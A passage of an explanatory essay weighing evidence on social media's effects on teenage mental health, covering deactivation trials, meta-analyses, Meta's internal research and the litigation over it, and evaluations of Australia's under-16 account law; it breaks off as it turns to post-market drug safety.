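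Studies without a comparison group have an even bigger problem. In one experiment, people who left Instagram for a week became less depressed and gained self-esteem, but so did people who kept using it. A study of only the first group would have made the break look effective. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) reports that psychologists raised this objection to a widely covered study because its researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to continue as usual.

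Some researchers have tried to create an equivalent of the placebo. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, they randomly assigned young people to cut down on phones, social media or water, or to change nothing. People on the "water diet" also make an effort and expect a result, so any extra improvement among those who cut down on social media is more likely to come from using it less. Allcott and colleagues had the same aim when they had their comparison group deactivate their accounts for a week, so that everyone would feel part of a deactivation study. But the treatment group deactivated for six weeks, which was a bigger commitment and paid $125 more.

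The people who take part may not be typical either. A heavy user who can't imagine a month without Instagram will turn down the money, and she may be the person whom quitting would help most or make most miserable.

### Twenty-seven experiments and one average

In 2024 Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments on social media and mental health. The average effect was about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero, and he concluded that the experiments did not support claims of harm. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that he had combined studies of one-day breaks from social media with studies of breaks lasting several weeks. If the first days offline are unpleasant, the short studies would cancel out the benefits of the longer breaks in the average.

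In 2025, Johannes Thrul of Johns Hopkins and his colleagues published a re-analysis of Ferguson's data that divided the studies by the length of the break. They reported that breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by about 0.17 SD, and that longer breaks, of a week or more, improved it by about the same amount. This fits the withdrawal explanation well. But they chose how to divide the studies after the original results were public, and each group contained only a few studies, so a new set of trials would be a much better test.

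Other reviews report different averages. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten trials and found that cutting down reduced depressive symptoms by 0.25 SD, after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The trials had 1,491 participants in total, or about 75 per group on average. A trial that size has 80% power to detect only effects of about 0.46 SD or larger, so many small trials that find no effect probably go unpublished, and a statistical adjustment can only estimate how many. More than 31,000 people completed the 2020 trials, which found effects at most a quarter as large as the review's 0.25 SD.

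The two sides are closest on the size of the effect. Ferguson's estimate of 0.09, the 0.09 from the four-week trial and the 0.085 from the college launch are almost the same, yet he calls his own no evidence of harm. He argues that effects this small are hard to tell apart from the noise that participants' expectations add to their questionnaire answers. That is a fair criticism of the trials in which people quit social media, but it is weaker against the college study, because students answering a general health survey in 2005 didn't know anyone would use it to judge Facebook.

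An effect of 0.09 SD would put about 340,000 more teenagers above the threshold for depression, under the same assumptions by which 0.05 SD would put 180,000 more above it. That is a lot of teenagers, but far too few to explain most of the rise since 2010.

### The case for harm and the case for doubt

Haidt and Rausch present their evidence most fully in *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), published on Haidt's newsletter, After Babel, after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user. Their best argument is that studies with different weaknesses agree. In a British survey of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for less than an hour, and among girls the ratio was 2.65. A study that followed 6,595 American adolescents found that heavy use predicted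 later symptoms, which suggests the link isn't only due to unhappy teenagers going online more. People also feel better when they quit. Expectations might explain that, but they can't explain why hospital-diagnosed mental disorders rose where fast internet arrived early.

Their evidence for that last point comes from natural experiments in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, which compare regions that got broadband at different times. In these studies mental health worsened most among the young, especially girls and women. Some of the studies use hospital records, so they don't depend on self-reports. But fast internet also brings games, pornography, shopping and all-night television, and the studies estimate the combined effect of all of these and social media. Haidt and Rausch think social media is the main harmful part, but the broadband data can't confirm that.

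They add that a product can be dangerous without changing a national average. A teenager blackmailed by a stranger over a photograph is seriously harmed even if the average score on a depression questionnaire stays the same. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* makes a similar distinction and notes that the two camps have been answering different questions.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, is the best-known critic of this case. In a 2024 essay in *Nature* she wrote that researchers, herself included, had looked for effects as large as Haidt describes and had found a mix of no effects and small ones. She thinks the link over time often runs the other way, with teenagers who already have problems using social media more, or differently. In a 2026 talk quoted by Masnick, a technology writer who strongly supports her view, she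 pointed out that teenage violence, drinking and pregnancy had fallen to historic lows over the past twenty years. These declines are evidence against the claim that this generation is damaged in every respect. They are weaker evidence against Haidt's narrower claim about depression, since a teenager who stays in her room with a phone is also less likely to get drunk or pregnant.

Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared the spread of Facebook with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread harm. Like the American trend, their comparison can't isolate Facebook's effect, because many other things changed at the same time, but it does show that the American pattern isn't universal.

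Studies that follow teenagers over time have not settled whether social media use or poor mental health comes first. In *New large study finds little evidence*, Cheng and Humphrey (2026) describe following more than 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester over three school years. They saw little sign that time on social media or games was harming the pupils' mental health, but the pupils estimated their own hours, and errors in such estimates tend to hide a link. Imperial College London's *Children's extended social media use linked to increased depression and anxiety* reports that heavier use was linked to later depression and anxiety among pupils at 31 London schools. Mireille Toledano, who works on the London study, still doubts that a ban for under-16s would solve children's problems.

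The doubters have the stronger case about the size of the effect, since none of the large causal studies has found an average effect near what would be needed to explain the whole rise in depression. But the evidence favors Haidt and Rausch's view that the effect is harmful. The college launch study and both large deactivation studies point to harm, and no causal study of comparable size points to a benefit. Almost all the people in those three studies were adults, however, and the one figure for young women on Instagram, 0.111 SD, gives some reason to think the effect on teenage girls could be larger than the average.

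### Baselines before a ban

The British government plans to ban social media for under-16s in spring 2027, which gives researchers an opportunity that Americans missed in 2006. The health research charity Wellcome is paying ten teams to measure young people's mental health before the ban begins and for at least a year afterwards. Catherine Sebastian, Wellcome's head of evidence for mental health, describes the projects in *We must study how the social media ban impacts youth mental health*. They will cost £9.3 million and involve more than 300,000 young people, according to EconoTimes' *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children* (2026).

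A ban covers every child in the country at once, so nobody can hold back a comparison group. One team will compare Britain with countries that have no such rule, another will compare under-16s with young adults, and a third will compare teenagers just under and just over 16. The third design is attractive because those teenagers are alike in nearly everything else, but the ban can also affect the ones it doesn't cover. A 16-year-old whose friends are mostly 15 may find that the people he used to message have gone. If that changes how he feels, the gap between the two ages will understate the ban's effect.

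## Research inside social media companies, and who could see it

Outside researchers studying Facebook's effect on students had to use old copies of its front page to work out when each college had joined. Meta, by contrast, records what its users do and can test a change by switching it on for a few million of them, chosen at random. Its staff studied how its products affected people, but most of what the public knows about those studies comes from leaks and lawsuits.

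### The Haugen documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave The Wall Street Journal and Congress a large collection of the company's internal documents. The Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm the mental health and body image of teenagers, especially girls. State attorneys general began investigating after those reports, and 29 states sued Meta in 2023 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

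The most quoted finding, from an internal survey, was that about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Meta replied that this figure covered only girls who already struggled with body image. It also said that for each of eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who struggled with the problem more often said Instagram helped than made things worse.

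The girls were guessing how they would have felt without Instagram, so neither set of answers measures an effect. The survey gave Meta a good reason to run an experiment, and the company was already experimenting with Instagram's design. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, describes Meta's project to hide like counts on posts, introduced in November 2019 to reduce teenagers' stress. Internal documents suggest that the company also hoped to improve its reputation. Outsiders can pay people to leave Instagram, but only Meta can hide like counts while keeping everything else the same.

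### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta started Project Mercury, a study with the survey firm Nielsen of what happens when people stop using Meta's apps. According to Firstpost's *What was Project Mercury that Meta quietly shut down* (2025), random samples of Facebook and Instagram users agreed to stay off the apps, some for a month, while researchers tracked their mood and how they compared themselves with others.

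The public learned of the study in November 2025 from a court filing by lawyers for American school districts, which are suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) describes the allegations. In the study, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers say that Meta then cancelled further work, blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. They quote a staff researcher who wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

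Meta agrees that it ran the study and stopped it, but disputes the reason. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), said that Mercury was a pilot for a larger project, meant to test whether researchers could remove the effects of participants' expectations. He said that Meta went no further because the pilot failed to do this, and that the people who felt better were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them.

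Stone's objection is serious, since the published trials that pay people to leave social media have the same weakness. But he went too far in saying that the result shows nothing about Facebook's actual effect. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better without it because they expect to or because they were right, and the pattern he described fits both explanations.

The lawyers' version also calls for some caution. They chose the quotations, and the documents behind them were not public when Reuters reported the filing. The researcher's remark about causation concerned social comparison, only one of the four outcomes. The result was also less of a secret than the filing suggests, because Allcott and colleagues published a similar finding in 2020, but the public did not know that Meta's own study pointed the same way. If Meta had published the pilot in 2020 along with Stone's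 reservations, other researchers could have judged those reservations.

### Shaping evidence without fraud

Leaving a study unpublished is the simplest way for a company to influence what outsiders believe. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe several other ways, none of which requires falsifying anything. They are academics arguing for stricter rules. Some of their claims rest on records, and others are inferences about motive.

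Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the Haugen documents and a second set, which four Meta employees gave to Congress, as evidence of unpublished findings. The employees allege that Meta deleted and edited evidence about the safety of children using its virtual reality headsets, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta says that any deletions protected children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer that the leaks represent a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may well be right, but people who leak documents choose the most damaging ones, so the leaks are a poor guide to what the remaining documents contain.

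Judges have seen some of the legal advice itself. Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work on teenagers to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. She ordered Meta to hand over the communications under the crime-fraud exception, which ends the secrecy of legal advice when a client uses it to further a fraud. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* says there were four documents, from November 2022 to July 2023, and quotes Meta calling the discussions routine.

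Other judges declined to apply the exception. In January 2026 a federal judge in California found that it did not cover certain Meta research documents (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June a federal magistrate judge rejected a similar argument about lawyers who had urged an employee to alter a slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). Williams needed only probable cause to rule as she did. There is good evidence that lawyers pressed researchers to change their work, but no settled finding that this was fraud.

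Meta's researchers have published favorable findings about Facebook, reporting that it helps people after a bereavement, is associated with longer life, and increases voter turnout. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each finding may be true, but object that they know of no published Facebook research on a safety measure that failed or did harm. They suspect that Meta tried several ways to reduce hate speech before it published one that seemed to work, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. The published study also has a clear weakness. Facebook acted during a surge of hate speech in 2020, and hate speech then fell on every platform, so almost anything Facebook did at the peak would have looked effective.

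### Choosing the test

A company can also influence a result through the study's design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' clearest example is the threshold for calling a result significant. In the 2020 election project, a collaboration between Meta and outside academics, votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower among people who left Facebook. The p-value was 0.015, meaning that if leaving Facebook made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 1.5% of the time.

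But the researchers tested many outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance, as with the ten products in the American software trial. To allow for this, they converted the p-value into a q-value, a larger number that accounts for how many tests they ran. The q-value for the Trump result was 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so they reported the effect as not significant.

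A 2010 paper by company researchers on Facebook use and well-being counted benefits as significant whenever p was below 0.1. By that rule, the fall in Trump votes would have been significant even after the correction, which put the value at 0.076.

The numbers are not in dispute, but they do not show that Meta chose the thresholds to suit itself. Different teams wrote the two papers more than a decade apart. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and the election researchers committed to it in advance and also published the uncorrected figure. The 2010 threshold is the weaker choice. Still, someone who read only the conclusions would think that Facebook improves well-being and does not change votes, even if the evidence for both effects were equally strong.

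In a second example, Meta put 63 temporary measures against harmful content in place while the election studies were running, and the researchers did not disclose them when they published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory's chimneys only while inspectors measure the smoke. Meta had an obvious reason to act before a tense election, so the timing does not prove that it wanted to change the results. The measures could also have affected a trial that same autumn, which studied the mood of people who left Facebook and Instagram. If the measures made the platforms less upsetting than usual, the trial would have understated the benefit of leaving.

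In a third example, researchers at X, formerly Twitter, reported that notes written by users to correct misleading posts reduced sharing, but they counted only sharing after a note appeared. Most sharing happens in a post's first hours. Later researchers counted sharing both before and after the note and could not detect an effect.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the election project's independent observer, concluded that Meta's control of the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked", according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In a later interview, Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said that Meta had paid for the work and would not allow experiments that required new engineering. These judgements are compatible,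 because researchers can study the permitted questions honestly and well even if the company has ruled out questions it would rather avoid.

### Paying for research

Companies can also influence research by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten scientists study a product, and five of them use methods that tend to find no harm. If a company funds those five, they will publish more, get better jobs, and referee other people's papers, even if the company never tells them what to write. Something like this happened in heart medicine, when drug companies supported the researchers whose methods made drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective.

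It is less clear whether this has happened with social media. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, while Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge funding from the company. They take this as a sign that many researchers fail to disclose the money. However, the comparison is between people and papers, and one grant may lead to several papers or none. They have better, more direct evidence from numerous researchers who had worked with a technology company or taken its money and had not declared it as a competing interest. They think most of these scientists did not see it as one.

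Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. The federal government granted $267 million for misinformation research over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's money goes to building products, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but 1% of its 2024 R&D spending would exceed the four-year federal total.

### How outsiders lost access

In the mid-2010s most social media companies let researchers collect data through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software request data. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users through an app. Companies then cut back the data available through their APIs, and most now offer researchers little or nothing.

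In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how public posts spread. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was offered only to approved academics and non-profit organisations, so most newsrooms could not use it. X ended affordable access for academics and told some of them to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

The Cambridge Analytica affair gave companies a real privacy reason to restrict personal data. That reason is much weaker for restricting CrowdTangle, which covered posts that anyone could see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that avoiding inconvenient findings was part of the motive, but they cite no internal document showing this.

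Researchers without an API can try scraping (using software to copy what a website displays) or ask users to share what they see. Both carry risks. Facebook threatened legal action against New York University's Ad Observatory, which collected political advertisements from volunteers' feeds. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Meta blocked scraping attempts and disabled some researchers' accounts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group reported that hate speech had increased under Elon Musk. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024.

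Even the data that companies shared had faults. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. After several teams had published papers, the data turned out to be missing a large share of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that it left out nearly half of the users with a known political preference, and they found no sign that this was deliberate. Outsiders could not have caught the error themselves because they had no other data to check it against. Companies also commonly require researchers to delete any post that the platform has removed. A study that follows this rule loses the worst material and will underestimate how much of it people saw.

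To measure harm to teenagers, researchers would need to link a teenager's feed to her answers on a health questionnaire. Reopening the old interfaces would not allow this, because they covered what people posted and shared, seldom what appeared in their feeds, and never how they felt afterwards. Meta has made this kind of link internally, and found that what it called "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, against 3.3% for other teenagers. This is a correlation, and Instagram may show more of this content to girls who look for it. But feed data measure exposure far better than asking girls how many hours they spend online.

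Outside researchers cannot yet do the same. In the current collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, to which Przybylski and Vuorre contribute, four teams will receive data on teenage users but may not ask for the content those users saw. They can therefore study how long teenagers spend on Instagram, but not whether diet videos are worse for them than football clips. The European Union has begun to require large platforms to share data with researchers, which may eventually change this.

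### The verdicts of March 2026

Lawsuits gave outsiders another way to see the companies' research, because each side in an American civil case can demand the other's documents before trial. The process is slow, and Project Mercury took more than five years to appear in a public filing.

New Mexico won a verdict against Meta on March 24, 2026, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their products since childhood, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles award was $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and Meta appealed in July.

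In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people. Education Week (2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He also limited users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Nobody knows whether that limit will help. The Bradford trial, which is testing a stricter limit of an hour a day, has not finished.

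Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, so one could reasonably object that jurors were in no position to decide. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok had asked the Los Angeles court to exclude the plaintiffs' scientific experts as unreliable. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in September 2025 that jurors could hear them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025).

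The objection is strong when the only evidence is an average. If social media worsens every teenager's depression score by 0.09 standard deviations, the share above the threshold for depression rises from 10% to about 11.7%, so social media accounts for roughly one in seven depressed teenagers. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and a depressed teenager picked at random would, much more likely than not, have been above the threshold without social media.

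The Los Angeles jury, though, heard evidence about one woman's life, and an average of 0.09 SD could include many people whom social media does not affect and a few whom it harms badly. Jurors also had to decide how the companies had behaved, including whether they designed their services to be addictive. Internal documents are strong evidence on that point because they record what staff knew and recommended.

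They are weaker evidence about the size of the harm. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* compares people with a close view of the platforms to witnesses in a trial, whose testimony counts although they may be mistaken. That seems right for Meta's researchers, who had better data than anyone outside the company. But a researcher's email can't replace the study it describes, and a verdict about one person gives no estimate of an average effect, so neither ends the evidence lag for teenagers.

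### The August trial and the settlement

The largest case opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of deliberately designing its products to addict children and hiding the danger. Jurors heard some evidence that outside researchers rarely get. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports a former Meta data scientist's testimony about Instagram's reminder to take a break, which almost no teenagers had switched on. The witness said a proposal to turn it on by default failed because of its effect on the company's core metrics. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record on child safety.

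The trial was due to last until October and include testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, but Meta settled on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments.

The size of the payment is weak evidence about the science, because a company can settle to avoid the risk of a much larger penalty, whatever it believes about its products. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. At that figure, just over a 1% chance of losing would justify paying $17 billion, although legal experts thought a penalty that large was unlikely or impossible.

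Under the settlement, Meta must restrict teenagers' use at night, limit their daily time and hide like counts by default. These changes would make a useful natural experiment, since 17-year-olds will get them and 18-year-olds will not. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, internal documents and raw data to check that the company complies. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of online platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

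## Australia's under-16 rule, with a survey planned from the start

On 10 December 2025, Australia became the first country to set a national minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. In the weeks before, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed more than 4,000 children and their parents, giving researchers a baseline.

The law, often called a ban, restricts only accounts, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts, and they choose their own ways of checking ages. Those that don't take such steps risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The regulator considered ten platforms to be covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat.

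### Who is in the study

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each paired with a parent. They answer surveys just before the law and about three, six, twelve and 24 months after it. The questions cover children's accounts, sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing, along with parents' stress and family arguments. With families' permission, the researchers also link the answers to national school tests, medical services and prescriptions, and track which apps some of the children use on their phones.

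Far fewer families have agreed to these extras than to the survey.

| Part of the study | Children taking part |
|---|---|
| Survey before the law | 4,121 |
| Three-month survey (a subsample, to avoid tiring people) | 1,021 |
| 24-month survey | 450 to 560 expected |
| Linked school test results | 443 of 3,036 eligible |
| Linked medical and prescription records | 283 of 3,036 eligible |
| Phone tracking, end of May 2026 | 127 of 3,036 eligible |

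The linked health records are too few to show much, because only some of the 283 children will ever see a psychologist. eSafety plans to ask families again and to analyse anonymous records for the whole population.

eSafety pays for the study and leads it, although it also enforces the law. Stanford University's Social Media Lab is its main academic partner, and eleven outside academics, Orben among them, advise it. The evaluation team works in a separate division from the staff who implement the law. The academics may publish whatever they find, and eSafety can check their papers for factual accuracy but can't stop them. These are good safeguards. They don't remove a problem that eSafety acknowledges, which is that children who resent the law may give misleading answers to a government survey about it.

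The study was planned earlier than is usual for this subject, but it was still rushed. Parliament passed the law in November 2024, a year before it took effect. eSafety's *SMMA Academic Advisory Group Meeting Minutes* (2026) dates the advisers' first meeting to 27 May 2025, and the ethics committee approved the study on 10 November, a month before the law took effect. That left time for only one baseline survey, at the height of the publicity. At that point 44% of the children expected the law to affect them badly, and that worry may have influenced their answers about wellbeing. An extra survey a year earlier would have shown how children's answers were changing before the law.

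### The first three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives results for the 803 children in the three-month survey who were still under 16. Before the law, 52.4% of them had an account on at least one restricted platform that they had used in the past four weeks. In March and April 2026, 42.1% did. The share who had used any restricted platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

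The two figures differ because most children who lost their accounts kept using the platforms without them. About 13% of the children had an account before the law and none afterwards. Most of them, 10% of the whole sample, still used a restricted platform, for example as a guest or through someone else's account. Only the other 3% had stopped. Another 5% of the sample had no account before the law but had one in the autumn.

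Most of the children who kept accounts did not need a clever way around the rule. Half of them said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. eSafety blames the platforms, and the children's answers support that, although as the regulator it has an interest in blaming the companies instead of the law or its own enforcement.

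The companies' own numbers look much more impressive, but like laptop logins, they are easy to count and are weak evidence of what happened to children. According to EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects*, platforms removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts when the law took effect. One child can have several accounts, though, and a child who loses an account can open another. eSafety warned that such totals are not enough to determine whether the companies have complied.

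The survey found no significant change in sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing, but the share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. These changes may not all be due to the law. The first survey continued into the start of the summer holidays and the follow-up took place during the school year, which probably explains why children also reported doing more homework. The children were also a few months older by the follow-up, and account ownership rises with age, so the law may have prevented slightly more accounts than the ten-point fall suggests.

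### What a 4.4-point fall can show about health

Suppose that stopping social media improves a child's wellbeing by 0.2 SD, more than three times the gain found among adults who left Facebook for six weeks. Suppose also that the law caused the whole 4.4-point fall in use. The other 95.6% of children gain nothing, so the average child gains

0.044 × 0.2 = 0.0088 SD

Under the standard sample-size rule, detecting that difference requires 15.7 / 0.0088², or about 200,000 children in each of two groups, one with the law and one without. The required number grows quickly as fewer children stop, as the table shows.

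| Children who stop | Average effect if stopping helps by 0.2 SD | Children needed per group | Children needed per group if stopping helps by 0.06 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 390 | 4,400 |
| Half | 0.1 | 1,600 | 17,000 |
| A quarter | 0.05 | 6,300 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 39,000 | 440,000 |
| 4.4% | 0.0088 | 200,000 | 2.3 million |

Following the same children over time helps, but nowhere near enough. If a child's wellbeing scores in two surveys correlate at 0.5, a before-and-after comparison of 803 children has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.12 SD at the strict significance level that eSafety uses. That is roughly 14 times the change in question. With 500 children left after two years, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.15 SD. The survey would therefore have found no change in wellbeing whether stopping does a child a lot of good, a lot of harm or nothing.

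The calculation could be too pessimistic. If losing an account helps even a child who still watches videos as a guest, perhaps because strangers can no longer message her, the relevant change is the ten-point fall in account ownership, and the study needs about 37,000 children per group. The law might also help children who kept using social media or never used it. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and some children wrote that they felt less left out. The total effect could therefore be larger than the table allows, but the survey has found no sign of it in wellbeing so far.

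### Just under and just over 16

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), a team at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales that is independent of the regulator, tried to supply the missing comparison group. For *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, they surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law and 408 of them again three months later. They compared adolescents just under and just over 16, a method called regression discontinuity that one of the Wellcome teams in Britain also plans to use. If the law reduced daily use, use should rise sharply at age 16.

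Barnes and colleagues estimated the jump at about five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which rules out almost nothing. They call the study underpowered. Most of the adolescents were too far from 16 to be included in the comparison, which used 49 just below the cut-off and 38 just above it. Even the planned sample of 450 was only large enough to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%.

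The simple before-and-after figures are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. These changes differ by about 17 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13. The law may have caused the difference, but it is risky to choose a comparison after seeing the figures, and older teenagers' use might have risen faster even without the law.

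Sixteen is also an awkward cut-off because other changes around that age could alter how much teenagers use social media. In most of Australia, it is the age of consent and the age at which they can start learning to drive, and many change or leave school around then. Barnes and colleagues also found that adolescents just above and just below the cut-off differed in socioeconomic status, which shouldn't happen if the two groups differ only in age.

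A larger sample would narrow the wide interval, but the design would still be weak for studying health, because teenagers just under and just over 16 have spent nearly the same time under the law. At the twelve-month survey, a girl who turned 16 a month earlier will have spent about eleven months under it, and a girl who turns 16 a month later will have spent twelve. If social media harms health over years, the two should be in nearly the same health. The comparison can show whether the law changes what teenagers do now, and it can detect effects that appear within weeks. Barnes and colleagues planned their own twelve-month survey for December 2026.

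### Did the policy fail, or did nobody try it?

People drew different conclusions from the Newcastle results. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that studies in Australia all suggest "a simple ban is ineffective". The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, replied that the platforms had barely switched them on, so the law had not been properly tested.

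The association has a commercial interest, but the data support its claim on this point. Among 14- and 15-year-olds in the Newcastle study who still used restricted platforms, 39% said a platform had asked their age, 27% had submitted a selfie or other picture, and 11% had shown photo ID. Barnes and colleagues mention that visits to pornographic websites in Britain fell by 30 to 50% after the law required age checks, so checks can change behaviour. Some of that fall may not be real, though, because VPN subscriptions surged at the same time.

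Woodward's conclusion is still a fair judgement of how the law worked in its first three months. A government copying the Australian law should expect the results to depend partly on whether platforms comply. Amrit Kaur Purba, in a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News, wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". Neither side can use these studies to show whether teenagers are better off without social media, the question that prompted the law, because too few teenagers went without it.

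The early baseline saved time. Both teams published within eight months of the law taking effect, whereas the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges took 17 years. But their evidence was mostly about social media use. The law's effect on mental health is still unknown, and researchers can't measure it, even with a baseline, while nearly everyone keeps using social media as before.

### Substitutes for a comparison group

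Like the planned British ban, the law covers every child in the country, so eSafety has no unaffected control group and has to look for substitutes. One of its plans is to compare children who give up their accounts with children who keep them. But children or their parents decide who gives up an account, and a family strict enough to make a child stop probably differs in other ways that affect wellbeing. The group that stopped is also small, at about 24 children, or 3% of the three-month survey, who had an account before the law. Comparing them with the rest would reliably detect only an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

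Other countries could serve as a comparison, provided their surveys use the same questions and their teenagers' mental health was changing in parallel with Australia's before the ban. Each new ban gives researchers another law to study but leaves fewer countries for comparison. Britain will soon follow Australia, and *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a journal editorial, lists France, Spain and Greece among the countries preparing bans.

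The remaining substitute is a comparison with earlier trends. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of New South Wales study that began with 375 matched pairs of parents and adolescents before the law and will follow them until May 2027. The researchers plan to treat the law as an interruption in a series of measurements. That method is most convincing with several measurements before the interruption, but they have only one. Because the adolescents were between 10 and 15 at the start, the researchers can estimate how anxiety normally changes with age, but not whether it was already rising or falling among Australian children of a given age.

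Population records can fill some of that gap. Australian pupils take national tests in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the government already records prescriptions and subsidised medical care. These records begin years before the law, so eSafety could check whether trends changed after it took effect. They cover enough children to detect a very small change, but a shift of 0.0088 standard deviations could just as easily come from a new test format or a shortage of psychologists.

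Stronger enforcement would improve the evidence more than any of these methods. eSafety's timeline shows it moving towards enforcement from the end of March 2026, and if platforms start to remove most under-16s, the survey answers from November 2025 will still be a usable baseline. Keeping enough of the children who gave them will be difficult, because eSafety expects about half the sample to drop out at each survey. They will also be hard to replace, because researchers often recruit teenagers through social media advertisements. O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026), in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, warn that the law is likely to make 13- to 15-year-olds harder to reach that way, and that this will get harder the better the law works. The study also ends after two years, while eSafety thinks some of the law's benefits may take five to ten years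 to appear.

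## Medicines: how harm is looked for after sale

A new medicine can't go on sale until its maker has measured what it does. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004), given to a Senate committee, describes two disasters that led to this rule in the United States. About 100 children died from a medicine made with antifreeze, and in 1938 Congress required companies to submit safety information before approval. After thalidomide caused birth defects in an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 children overseas, Congress added in 1962 that companies must also show that a drug works.

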